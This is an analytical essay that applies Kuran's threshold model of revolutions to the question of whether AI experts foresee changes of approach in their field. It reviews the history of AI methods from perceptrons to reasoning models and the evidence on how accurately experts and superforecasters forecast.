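- *N* is the satisfaction of being honest, which grows as a person's public position gets closer to their private one.

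As *S* rises, the left side of the formula grows and the right side shrinks. Each person therefore has a threshold, the share of others who must be protesting before that person joins.

In *Now out of Never* (1991), his article on Eastern Europe, Kuran imagines a society of ten people. Each person joins a protest once the share of people protesting reaches their threshold. The thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 protests whatever the others do, which brings the share to 10%. Nobody else will join at 10%, so the protest stops growing.

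Now suppose an official treats the second person badly, and that person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%. The second person joins the first, which brings the share protesting to 20%. That is enough for the third person to join, which is enough for the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. The last person stays at home because their threshold is 100%.

The table adds a third society, in which nine people would all join as soon as they saw two protesters.

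| Society | Thresholds (%) | Average threshold | Protest stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 47% | 10% |
| After the change | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 46% | 90% |
| Nine people who need two others | 0, then 20 nine times | 18% | 10% |

On the first morning, an observer would see the same thing in all three societies: one protester and nine apparently loyal citizens. The first two societies differ only by a change in one person's mind. Even an observer who learned the average threshold would be misled, because the third society is on average by far the readiest to protest, yet it stays quiet. Kuran cites a study of France from 1830 to 1960 that likewise found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence.

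Opinion polls would help only a little. People who hide their views from neighbours may also hide them from a pollster, and those who answer honestly may not know what they would do in a crowd. Communist governments did run polls, but they guarded the results. Each issue of the Czechoslovak government's polling bulletin warned researchers that it was not for the public, "not even for your friends and acquaintances".

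Lipset and Bence make a similar point with chaos theory, the mathematics of systems in which tiny differences grow into large ones. In such systems, as in the weather, moments when a small change can have a large effect arise constantly, and collecting more data does not remove the unpredictability. Chazel, a French sociologist, also sees some merit in the case for unpredictability, because whether people will mobilise is so uncertain.

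### Whether the theory rules anything out

A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that with Kuran's theory one could "predict anything and its opposite or nothing at all". Kuran can say that the thresholds were low enough if a revolution happens and too high if it doesn't. Nobody can observe the thresholds, so neither outcome counts against his theory.

Later uses of the idea make this worry more serious, because an idea that fits many different events may explain little about any one of them. Macy and Evtushenko list studies that apply related models to audience booing, crime sprees and failed share offerings. Sunstein's *Preference Falsification* (2025) includes the elections of Barack Obama and Donald Trump among the events the idea helps explain, although American voters have a secret ballot and pollsters question them constantly.

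Kuran replies that the theory can identify fragile conditions even though it cannot date the event. His 1989 article proposes a measure of "revolutionary potential", the size of the possible shift in public support minus the size of the push needed to start it. In the first society of ten, a false rumour that two people were protesting could start a movement that reached 90%. The possible shift is 80 percentage points and the push is 10, so the potential is 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a society where no rumour could start a revolution, the potential would be 0.

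To calculate the measure, however, we would have to know the thresholds. Kuran hoped that new survey methods would let researchers estimate them. But he also saw that if a researcher announced that a country's revolutionary potential was high, the announcement might set off the revolution or lead the government to prevent it.

The theory is more useful for identifying which developments matter. In Kuran's model, growing discontent can make a revolution possible but cannot start one by itself. A government can start one by relaxing repression, which makes protest safer. He thinks this happened in France before 1789 and in Iran, where the Shah made two popular changes, giving the press more freedom and allowing open trials for civilians in military courts.

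The critic's own account of the Soviet collapse fits this rather well. In 1921 Lenin allowed private trade while banning all opposition. Gorbachev also wanted economic reform, but only the Communist Party was holding the country together, and he loosened its hold on politics to get that reform, which in Kuran's terms lowered everyone's threshold.

Kuran published his warning about relaxed repression in April 1989, when Gorbachev had been loosening controls for several years. The article contains no forecast for Eastern Europe, where communist governments began to fall that autumn. Kuran therefore did not predict the most famous example of the mechanism he had worked out, even though he could see one of its main triggers.

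Kuran (1995) argued in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* that revolutionary surprises will continue. The *American Journal of Sociology* printed the article next to one by Randall Collins on predicting the Soviet collapse. The two positions can be reconciled, because Collins had forecast a decline within twenty years and Kuran denies only that anyone can reliably predict the moment of a revolution.

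Under this theory, Sovietologists can be excused for not naming 1989 or 1991, but not for leaving collapse out of the range of possible outcomes. Anyone who accepts that public loyalty may be false has a reason to keep collapse in that range, as Dallin recommended. The theory also fits the crowds of Leipzig and Prague better than the end of the Soviet Union, where the decisive acts were a failed coup and an agreement between three republican leaders.

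### What language researchers thought their colleagues believed

If AI researchers misjudge one another's views, opinion in the field could also change faster than anyone expects. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey that tested for such misjudgments in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers can handle human language. The survey ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT appeared. The 327 active researchers it covers, about 5% of those who qualified, stated their own views and then predicted how many colleagues would agree.

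One statement was that scaled-up versions of existing techniques would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field, given the computing power and data that could exist this century. Respondents expected about 47% of their colleagues to agree, but only 17% did, which was the largest gap in the survey. They underestimated support for an older approach. Half of them thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as grammar, would be necessary for some important problems.

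Psychologists call this kind of error pluralistic ignorance. Unlike preference falsification, it can happen when nobody is hiding their views. Michael and colleagues suggest that researchers get a distorted picture from conferences, social media and peers who resemble them, all of which may overrepresent people with loud opinions. They also describe a young researcher who avoids an important topic for fear that reviewers won't value it. That would be closer to what Kuran describes, but the survey did not measure how often it happens.

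Someone who applied the threshold model to these results in mid-2022 would have made a poor forecast. A large majority was sceptical of scaling but did not know it was a majority, so the field might have seemed ready to turn against scaling. Instead, OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and large numbers of researchers moved towards large language models. A few companies' results mattered more than most researchers' private beliefs.

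The survey is also some evidence against the claim that people with a stake in a field neglect the chance of a sudden downturn. Asked about an "NLP winter", in which funding and jobs would fall by at least half from their peak, 30% expected one within ten years and 62% within thirty. Respondents' own jobs were at risk, but 73% of them worked in universities, where a stall in scaling might have been welcome. Some also pointed out that NLP could merge with the rest of AI, which would not be a stall.

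By 2026, researchers no longer hid their doubts about the current approach, and some at Google DeepMind had described them as widespread. If most insiders already know that their colleagues have doubts, revealing those doubts is unlikely to cause a sudden change.

### Popper's argument about future knowledge

A change of method in AI may be hard to date for a different reason, because someone may first have to discover something. The philosopher Karl Popper made a general argument about this in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what we will come to know. If we knew it today, it would not be a future discovery. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history, at least where it depends on new knowledge.

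Another philosopher, Alasdair MacIntyre, later illustrated the point with the wheel. Suppose someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it. Likewise, anyone who had fully described the transformer in 2012 would have invented it five years early.

Popper's argument concerns the content of a discovery. A forecaster can still estimate how often discoveries come without knowing what they will be, much as we can say how often it rains in April without knowing which days will be wet. Suppose, for illustration, that a field changes its main method about once every 15 years, and that a change is equally likely at any time. The chance of at least one change within *t* years is then 1 − e^(−*t*/15), or about 6% for one year, 28% for five and 49% for ten.

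A forecaster could give those figures without knowing what the new method would be. The rate, however, is hard to choose. Changes of method are rare and people disagree about which ones count, so the historical average is based on few cases. The rate may also change. If more researchers, or AI systems that do research, doubled it, the five-year chance would rise from 28% to 49%.

The argument also does not apply to methods that someone has already described. Researchers had worked on neural networks for decades before AlexNet won its contest in 2012. A forecaster in 2010 only had to judge whether a known method would soon start to work much better, not invent one. That judgment may be hard, but Popper gives no reason to think it is impossible.

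Finally, a discovery can surprise the public long after its discoverers know about it, as the fall in OpenAI's loss did in 2026. The timing of that change was knowable, but hidden from outsiders.

### A result needs no crowd, but its adoption may

In Kuran's model, change depends on how many people protest openly. A lone protester usually achieves nothing, however many people secretly agree. But a program that works will keep working even if every other researcher expects it to fail. AlexNet's creators needed a good network, two graphics cards and a public contest to score it, but they didn't have to wait for anyone to join them. Researchers also risk much less by dissenting. A rejected paper or grant can damage a career, but they don't risk prison, so there is less reason to expect widespread false loyalty.

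Adoption is more like a protest movement, because a researcher gains more from switching to a new method if others have switched too. Those other researchers write shared software, referee papers and hire people who know the method. Kuran draws a parallel with Kuhn, who argued that growing tension within individual scientists prepares the way for a scientific revolution. He also cites research on the spread of technology, in which some people adopted an innovation before they were convinced it was better. A new AI method could therefore remain marginal for years and then spread quickly once enough people used it.

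Investment in AI may have thresholds as well. An investor who privately doubts that the current approach will pay off may still profit by holding on while others are buying, and may plan to sell when others do. If many investors think this way, a small disappointment could lead them to withdraw their money quickly, and progress could stall even though the method still worked. As with revolutions, a forecast can affect the outcome. A prominent prediction of a stall might frighten investors into causing one, and a prediction of rapid progress might attract the money that makes it possible.

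Investors' doubts are easier to detect than East German citizens' doubts were, because an investor who expects a company's shares to fall can sell them without announcing it, and the price reflects some of that selling. Share prices are a weaker signal of doubt about private companies, whose shares rarely change hands.

Forecasters also have more to observe when a method spreads than when it is discovered. After AlexNet, anyone following the image-recognition contest could watch researchers switch. A forecaster who could not have dated the breakthrough could still have predicted much of what followed. Repeating the survey by Michael and colleagues every year could reveal that researchers were becoming privately willing to switch before they did so in public.

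## Who foresaw AI's earlier changes of approach

AI researchers have changed their main approach several times since the 1950s, so their history tests the claim more directly than the Soviet case does. If the claim is right, the leading researchers of each period should have been slower to expect the next change than people with less to lose. Five episodes are documented well enough to check: the decline of early neural networks in the 1960s, the boom in expert systems in the 1980s, the return of neural networks around 2012, the move to large language models between 2017 and 2020, and the arrival of reasoning models in 2024.

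### The perceptron dispute

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network, with money from the US Office of Naval Research. Its main rival was symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who worked on symbolic AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what perceptrons could not do.

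A simple perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and answers yes if the total exceeds a threshold, *t*. With two inputs, whose weights are *a* and *b*, it cannot compute even "exclusive or", which requires a yes when exactly one input is on and a no otherwise.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the answer must be no, so *t* ≥ 0.
- With only one input on, the answer must be yes, so *a* > *t* and *b* > *t*.
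- With both inputs on, the answer must be no, so *a* + *b* ≤ *t*.

If *a* and *b* each exceed *t*, their sum exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t* because *t* is not negative. The third condition is then impossible.

Researchers already knew that a network with another layer between the inputs and the output could solve the problem, but they disagreed about whether anyone would find a good way to train one. Minsky and Papert offered their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile" and recommended research to confirm or reject it. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied in 1970 that they had treated a "temporary handhold" as the final structure. Block was right, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams did not make a practical training method, backpropagation, widely known until 1986.

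*Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) repeats the usual story that researchers largely abandoned perceptrons because of Minsky and Papert's book. Olazaran (1991) interviewed many of the people involved for *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* and found that two of the three main groups had left the field before the book appeared. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved on to antennas and telephone systems, and a group at the Stanford Research Institute stopped in 1966 when its funding ran out. Rosenblatt carried on but could not raise money for a large machine. The switch therefore took several years, and there was no measured trend for it to break.

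Both sides had money at stake. Minsky told Olazaran that perceptron researchers were seeking funds for bigger machines although they seemed to be getting nowhere. Papert later retold the dispute as a fairy tale in The Daily Papert's *One AI or Many?*. He cast himself and Minsky as the huntsman sent to kill Snow White so that her sister could keep the Defense Department's research money.

Olazaran concludes that Minsky and Papert's view of multilayer networks was not inherently stronger than Block's. That seems fair about the long-term forecast, but a funder in 1969 had good reason to hesitate. Marshall Yovits, who had managed Rosenblatt's grant at the Office of Naval Research, thought a larger machine would have been pointless with the hardware of the time.

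### What the symbolic researchers expected of their own method

Minsky and his allies were also too optimistic about symbolic AI. Muehlhauser's review for Open Philanthropy, *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), quotes several examples. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Minsky wrote that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved "within a generation".

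Later writers have exaggerated this optimism. They often quote Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. Minsky denied making the most extravagant forecast attributed to him, which appeared in *Life* magazine in 1970. In a 1972 survey, 42% of the computer scientists who responded put human-level AI more than fifty years away.

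The best-known dissenter was the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider to the field. He argued in a 1965 report that the methods of the time would not lead to general intelligence. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons, and that AI researchers barely responded to him.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, made an even more useful forecast in 1963. He wrote that simulating networks of nerve cells had "a long-range future", but he expected nothing spectacular for a decade or two unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology. Shannon was an insider who had attended AI's founding workshop in 1956, but his reputation did not depend on either method winning.

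Once most researchers had chosen symbolic AI, they began to treat the lack of a rival as evidence in its favour. In 1976 Simon and his colleague Allen Newell supported their theory of intelligence partly by citing "the absence of specific competing hypotheses". Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* quotes a 1983 textbook by Elaine Rich, which gave two sentences to attempts to learn from random networks and dismissed them because "none of them have met with any degree of success". That was a defensible summary of the results so far, but students who relied on it would have learned nothing about a method that researchers were about to revive.

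The revival was quick. According to figures Olazaran cites, the number of neural network researchers grew from 200 to 1,200 between 1986 and 1988. Most came from outside computer science. In a 1990 survey of 700 of them, 34% had a background in electrical engineering, 19% in physical science and only 18% in computer science. When a speaker at a 1986 conference mentioned Widrow's work from 1963, Widrow had to raise his hand and introduce himself because nobody recognised him.

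In 1988 the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who defended the symbolic approach, wrote that the old arguments against neural networks still held and that, as far as they could tell, "nothing of any importance has happened".

### Insiders who warned about expert systems

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules and uses a separate program to apply them. The most famous one, XCON, worked out the parts needed for each order at the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC said that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, co-founded three companies and claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. By 1986 AI's main American conference attracted about 5,100 people and 110 exhibitors,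 according to *The AAAI-86 Conference Exhibits*.

Several leading researchers had already warned that the boom might end badly. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records a panel discussion at the 1984 conference, where Yale professor Drew McDermott described a worst case in which, within five years, the government's self-driving vehicles and every start-up failed, and nobody could get money for AI. He said that some people called this the "AI Winter".

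Another Yale professor, Roger Schank, told the audience that he didn't much believe in expert systems. He predicted that large companies would hire people with little training in AI, be disappointed by the results and complain to senior officials in the Defense Department. Schank ran a software company, so he had money at stake as well as a career in AI.

But McDermott did not think the worst case, or even a milder version, was very likely. Ron Ohlander, representing DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, expected government funding to continue for some time. By the end of 1987 DARPA had abandoned its autonomous vehicle project, and most of McDermott's scenario then came true. McDermott had passed Dallin's test for Sovietologists, since the outcome fell within the range he considered possible, but he underestimated how likely it was.

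Customers found that a system meant to replace scarce experts needed new experts to maintain it. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Senator adds that the systems were unreliable outside the narrow subjects their rules covered, and that cheaper general-purpose computers overtook the special machines built to run them. Useful parts survived inside ordinary database software. The approach stalled, but no single method replaced it.

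It is hard to say how abrupt the change was, because there was no common measure of how well expert systems worked. The best evidence comes from publications. At a conference for AI systems already in use, the word "expert" appeared in the titles of 8 of 21 papers in 1991, 1 of 19 in 1992 and 5 of 16 in 1993. By then, expert systems had disappeared from the titles at the researchers' own conference. References to AI in English-language books kept falling for much longer, and by 2010 they were less than a third as common as at their peak.

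### Neural networks return

Neural networks lost favour again in the 1990s. In March 1995 Vladimir Vapnik, who co-invented a rival method, the support vector machine, bet a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks essentially like those of 1995. His colleague Larry Jackel bet that within five years researchers would understand why large networks worked as well as they did. Both lost, as Vapnik, who had a stake in the rival method, dismissed neural networks too confidently and Jackel was too hopeful about them.

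Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal led a small group that kept working on neural networks. All three were established professors, but many specialists in computer vision did not take their methods seriously. Early in 2012 LeCun withdrew a paper from a leading vision conference and complained to its organisers that reviewers were ignorant of his kind of method or hostile to it. That autumn AlexNet, a neural network built by Hinton and two of his students, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest.

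An entry in that contest could name five objects for each picture, and it made an error if none was correct. The winners' error rates were 28.2% in 2010, 25.8% in 2011 and 16.4% in 2012. The best 2012 entry without a neural network had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 2011 winner's.

Error had been falling by 2.4 percentage points a year. AlexNet cut it by 9.4 points in one year, almost four years of progress, so it arrived about three years early. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of jumps in technology, therefore does not count AlexNet as even a ten-year jump. That result is weak evidence of continuity, because the earlier trend is based on only two contests.

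Researchers switched faster than after any earlier change. In 2013 the great majority of ImageNet entries used deep neural networks. Later that year Ross Girshick, who had helped develop the leading hand-designed method for locating objects in pictures, reported that a neural network had beaten the previous best result by more than 30%. He and his co-authors recalled that people at the 2012 contest workshop vigorously debated whether AlexNet's success mattered. Girshick had more to lose than most from the switch, but he tested the new method and adopted it within about a year.

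### Transformers and the disagreement about scale

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. On a standard English-to-German test, it beat the previous best score by more than two points on a 100-point scale. In their paper, they mentioned plans to apply the design to images, audio and video, but they did not forecast that it would produce a general-purpose assistant.

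Evidence that larger models would keep improving was also public by then. In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu showed that error fell predictably with more data in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. OpenAI committed far more resources to this idea, training a series of language models that reached 175 billion parameters with GPT-3 in 2020.

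Many academics doubted that OpenAI's approach would lead to real understanding. Gary Marcus argued in January 2018 that deep learning would have to be combined with other techniques to reach general intelligence. In 2020 the linguist Emily Bender and the computer scientist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text could not learn what the text meant, and their paper won an award at the main conference on language processing. Neither argument rules out useful language models, so the success of those models does not by itself refute either one. But a reader in 2020 could easily have concluded that the approach was a dead end.

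How sudden the change looks depends on the measure. GPT-3's loss was close to what OpenAI had expected based on smaller models. Its ability to do arithmetic without special training improved less gradually. The next-largest version solved about half of two-digit additions and subtractions, and the full model solved nearly all of them.

Researchers adopted the transformer much sooner than they accepted the case for scaling. Google released BERT, a transformer, in October 2018, and more than 150 studies had examined it by the end of 2020. Yet the language researchers surveyed in 2022 were still mostly sceptical of scaling.

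Senator counted papers at AI's main American conference with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title. The count was one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. The rise began more than three years after GPT-3, at the first conference whose submission deadline, the previous summer, came after ChatGPT's release. Title counts miss earlier papers that used other names for the same models, but they suggest that most researchers waited for a convincing product.

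### Reasoning models

OpenAI announced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and reported that it solved 74% of the problems in a difficult American school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Karthik Valmeekam, Kaya Stechly and Subbarao Kambhampati, whose group had argued that language models cannot plan, found that o1 solved 97.8% of a set of block-stacking problems, compared with 62.6% for the best earlier language model. Most of Epoch AI's trend lines also jump at about this time.

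Some researchers had seen the potential of giving AI programs more computation when they are used. In 2021 Andy Jones, then working independently, used the board game Hex to show that a program could make up for less training by searching longer before each move. Noam Brown, who had built champion poker programs, joined OpenAI in July 2023 and said publicly that he wanted to make such methods work more generally.

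Other experts expected less from reinforcement learning, or less progress over the next few years. In 2016 LeCun compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake, with learning from unlabelled data as the cake. The comparison still reasonably describes how much each stage teaches a model, but it gives little idea of how much reinforcement learning would improve mathematics and programming. In April 2024 Marcus argued that language models were reaching diminishing returns. The evidence from pretraining partly supported him, but five months later reinforcement learning became a new source of progress.

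The leading companies switched within about six months. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own model and method in January 2025, and Anthropic followed in February. OpenAI had invested more in pretraining than almost any other company, but it lost little by adding reinforcement learning because the new stage built on its existing models. The quick switch is therefore weak evidence about how a company would respond to a method that made its existing models worthless.

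### How often technologies jump

The AI Impacts study puts these changes in a wider context. For each trend, it compared a new record with the level that earlier progress implied. In its example, a measure that had been rising by 2 a year goes from 600 to 800 in five years. At the earlier rate, that rise would have taken a hundred years, so the record is 95 years early.

They examined 38 trends and found a jump of at least ten years' progress in 20 of them, and of at least a hundred years' progress in 15. Some of the earlier trends were too unclear to trust. Only ten events, affecting 12 of the trends, produced a hundred-year jump that clearly broke with the past. Nuclear weapons, for example, were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. Chess programs made no jump of even ten years between 1984 and 2018.

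These proportions are too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. They began with about ninety suggested changes that might have been sudden (AI Impacts, 2019). *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts 37 trends, which makes little difference. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate study on LessWrong, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It supposes that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, which would be 8% of technologies, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

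A jump can also mark the start of faster progress. The highest temperature at which a material could superconduct had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year until a discovery in 1987 put it 140 years ahead of the trend. After that, it rose by 5.7 degrees a year. A forecaster who treated the discovery as a one-time gain would have underestimated progress in the following years too. The reasoning models of 2024 also brought a jump followed by faster progress, but the jump was much smaller.

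### Which way the leading researchers erred

The table classifies the five episodes. The judgments are rough, since leading researchers rarely agreed with one another.

| Change | Leading researchers' main error | Who led the change or warned of it | How long the switch took |
|---|---|---|---|
| Away from perceptrons | Dismissed multilayer networks and overrated symbolic AI | Rivals within AI | Several years, mostly before 1969 |
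| End of the expert systems boom | Overrated expert systems | Senior insiders | From about 1987 into the 1990s |
| Return of neural networks | Dismissed a rival | A persistent minority within AI | One to two years in image recognition |
| Large language models | Doubted that scale would achieve much | Company researchers | About two years for transformers, longer for scale |
| Reasoning models | No clear shared error | A leading company | About six months among large laboratories |

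Leading researchers dismissed or underrated another approach in three episodes and overrated their own in two, with the perceptron dispute counting as both. Five cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they fit the narrower claim that experts underestimate the chance that their approach will be replaced. Having a stake in that approach is only one possible reason. Neural networks worked badly on most problems for decades, so anyone who predicted each year that they would not take over the following year was nearly always right. The mistake was to stop considering the possibility, as in Rich's textbook.

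The evidence that having a stake in an approach biases forecasts is mixed, even where it should be strongest. Feigenbaum, who had companies to promote, overrated expert systems. But Schank, who also had a company, warned against them, and Girshick abandoned a method he had helped create.

No complete outsider led any of the five changes. Dreyfus identified the limits of symbolic AI but did not develop a working alternative. Hinton and his students were newcomers to the ImageNet contest, but Hinton had worked on neural networks since the 1970s, so he counts as an outsider to computer vision but not to AI. A forecaster looking for the next method would have done better to watch neglected groups inside AI than to rely on its external critics.

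Such a forecaster would also have had to watch many groups that failed. Few people now remember case-based reasoning, which solved new problems by adapting old solutions and dominated AI's main conference in 1990. Douglas Lenat's Cyc project began in the 1980s as an attempt to give a computer common sense by entering facts and rules by hand. It has accumulated 30 million rules but has not become the basis of modern AI. In 2017 Hinton himself proposed "capsule networks" to fix what he considered serious flaws in the usual image-recognition networks, but they have not replaced those networks. A history that includes only the successful dissenters makes persistence look like a much better sign of being right than it was.

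Readers in the 1960s had to judge the dissenters without knowing who would turn out to be right. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, attacked AI in 1961 by misapplying a theorem from mathematical logic, four years before Dreyfus published his much better critique. Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the optimists if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject at the time, but would probably have sided with Shannon after more than 40 hours. He admits he can't be sure, because he read Dreyfus knowing what happened over the next fifty years.

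## Whether people with a stake forecast worse: the measurements

Probabilities that people wrote down beforehand are better evidence than stories about who foresaw a change, because the stories depend on which names people remember and the written record includes forecasters who were wrong. Nobody has compared the accuracy of forecasters who have a stake with that of equally knowledgeable forecasters who don't, but several studies compare groups that differ in expertise, employer or fame, which partly overlap with having a stake.

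### Fourteen essays from 1969

The Soviet case offers one small table, the split by profession that Lipset and Bence found among the contributors to Brzezinski's 1969 collection.

| | Academics | Non-academics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took collapse seriously | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Did not | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small tables, measures how likely such a split would be by chance. If profession had nothing to do with opinion, the six who took collapse seriously would be a random draw from the fourteen, one of 3,003 equally likely groups of six.

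- Drawing four non-academics and two academics can happen in 15 × 28 = 420 ways.
- Drawing five non-academics and one academic can happen in 6 × 8 = 48 ways.
- Drawing all six non-academics can happen in one way.

That makes 469 draws out of 3,003, a probability of 0.16. If we also count the equally unlikely splits in the other direction, the probability rises to 0.28. Researchers usually want a figure below 0.05 before they rule out chance. With twice as many contributors in the same proportions, it would have been 0.03, so the pattern may be real, but fourteen people are too few to establish it.

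The result also depends on who counts as an academic. Brzezinski and Fainsod were professors, so Lipset and Bence must have put Robert Conquest, a historian, among the non-academics. Counting him as an academic raises the probability from 0.16 to 0.34.

In any case, a university post is a poor measure of whether someone has a stake. Two of the non-academics, Eugene Lyons and Isaac Don Levine, were journalists who had made their names attacking Soviet communism, so their reputations stood to gain from its failure.

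### Tetlock's experts

From the mid-1980s to 2003, Philip Tetlock ran the largest study of expert forecasts, with 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a government's deficit rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert gave each one a probability. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock compared the resulting probabilities, about 82,000 in all, with those from simple rules, including one that gave every answer a probability of one third.

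Experts forecasting in their own field did no better than experts from other fields who followed the news. A doctorate, long experience or access to classified information made almost no difference either. Outcomes that the experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened about 15% of the time.

Thinking style mattered more. Tetlock used a questionnaire to separate "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, from "foxes", who combine many ideas and doubt them all. Foxes were better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own speciality, where they knew enough to find support for whatever their theory implied.

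Experts whom journalists often consulted also tended to be less accurate than obscure ones. Famous commentators have more reputation to lose, so this comparison is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of a stake. But overconfidence may have helped make them famous, since broadcasters like guests who sound sure of themselves.

As part of the study, Tetlock asked specialists in 1988 whether the Soviet Communist Party's control would be stronger, weaker or much the same five years later. In a 1999 article, *Theory-Driven Reasoning About Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics*, he reported that nearly half expected the party to be firmly in power in 1993. Across all the countries and events in the article, experts who were at least 80% confident were right 45% of the time.

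Tetlock then asked the experts to look again at their forecasts. Those who had been wrong rarely concluded that their theory was at fault. Some argued that the August 1991 coup had almost succeeded, and would have if the plotters had been more competent and less drunk. Others said that they had only been wrong about the date, or that an outside shock had spoiled a sound forecast. Some said that politics is too unpredictable for one failure to mean much, or that their mistake was the safer one to make.

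Any of these defences could be true, but they are suspicious because experts who had been right seldom said that they had almost been wrong. Hedgehogs used the defences most.

The defences would suit someone with a career to protect, but Tetlock measured how experts thought and did not measure what they stood to lose. His results therefore support the view that Sovietologists failed because of their methods more strongly than the view that they failed because of what they had at stake.

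### AI researchers' dates and what happened

Nearly everyone who answers a survey of AI researchers has a career in the field, so these surveys can measure how wrong insiders are but not whether outsiders would do better. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the longest-running series in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2061. That date barely moved in the 2022 survey, to 2060, then dropped 13 years to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

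*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the last change in the forecasts was a response to evidence or an old habit of placing human-level AI some 15 to 25 years ahead. Habit alone would have kept the forecast distance constant, but it shrank from 45 years to 38 and then to 24, so the researchers were responding to something.

The wording of the question affected the answers as much as seven years of progress did. In the 2023 survey, researchers who were asked for a year gave one 17 years away. When the question was about the probability by certain years, the answers implied 34 years. A bias due to careers would have to be large to be noticeable next to a difference of that size.

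The surveys also asked about specific milestones, and Alexander graded those forecasts in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*. The 352 researchers who answered in 2016 had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. The only result outside the ranges they were 90% sure of was that AI had still not beaten the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

The 2022 survey did much worse. Nine milestones arrived before the researchers' median date, eight of them outside the 90% range, and none arrived after it. ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and met five milestones that the researchers had placed between four and ten years away. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done, such as beating top professionals at poker, which a program did in 2019 but they expected in 2027.

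The grades are partly a matter of opinion. Alexander counts two milestones, transcribing speech and reconstructing a scene from video, as achieved in one table but not in the other. If both had happened by 2022, the researchers' record that year would be slightly worse.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. If an event comes in 2023, someone who answered "six years" in both 2016 and 2022 will have been off by one year the first time and five the second. The figures partly fit this, since the predicted date for the typical milestone moved three years later over the six years between the surveys.

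The 2016 survey now looks less accurate than it once did. Its respondents expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, while the 2022 respondents said 2037. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in September 2026. The 2016 forecast was therefore at least 40 years too late.

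In 2022, researchers who gain money and status from progress in AI expected too little of it. The simplest version of the claim about stakes implies that they should, if anything, have expected too much.

### Specialists and superforecasters on the same questions

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, held a tournament with 169 participants, who were either superforecasters or specialists in AI, climate, nuclear weapons or disease. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. Three concern benchmarks: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts).

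| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The specialists gave each outcome two to four times as much probability. If the four outcomes were independent, we could multiply those ratios, and the evidence would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on language models improving quickly, so they are closer to one event than to four, and the ratio is nearer to 3 to 1.

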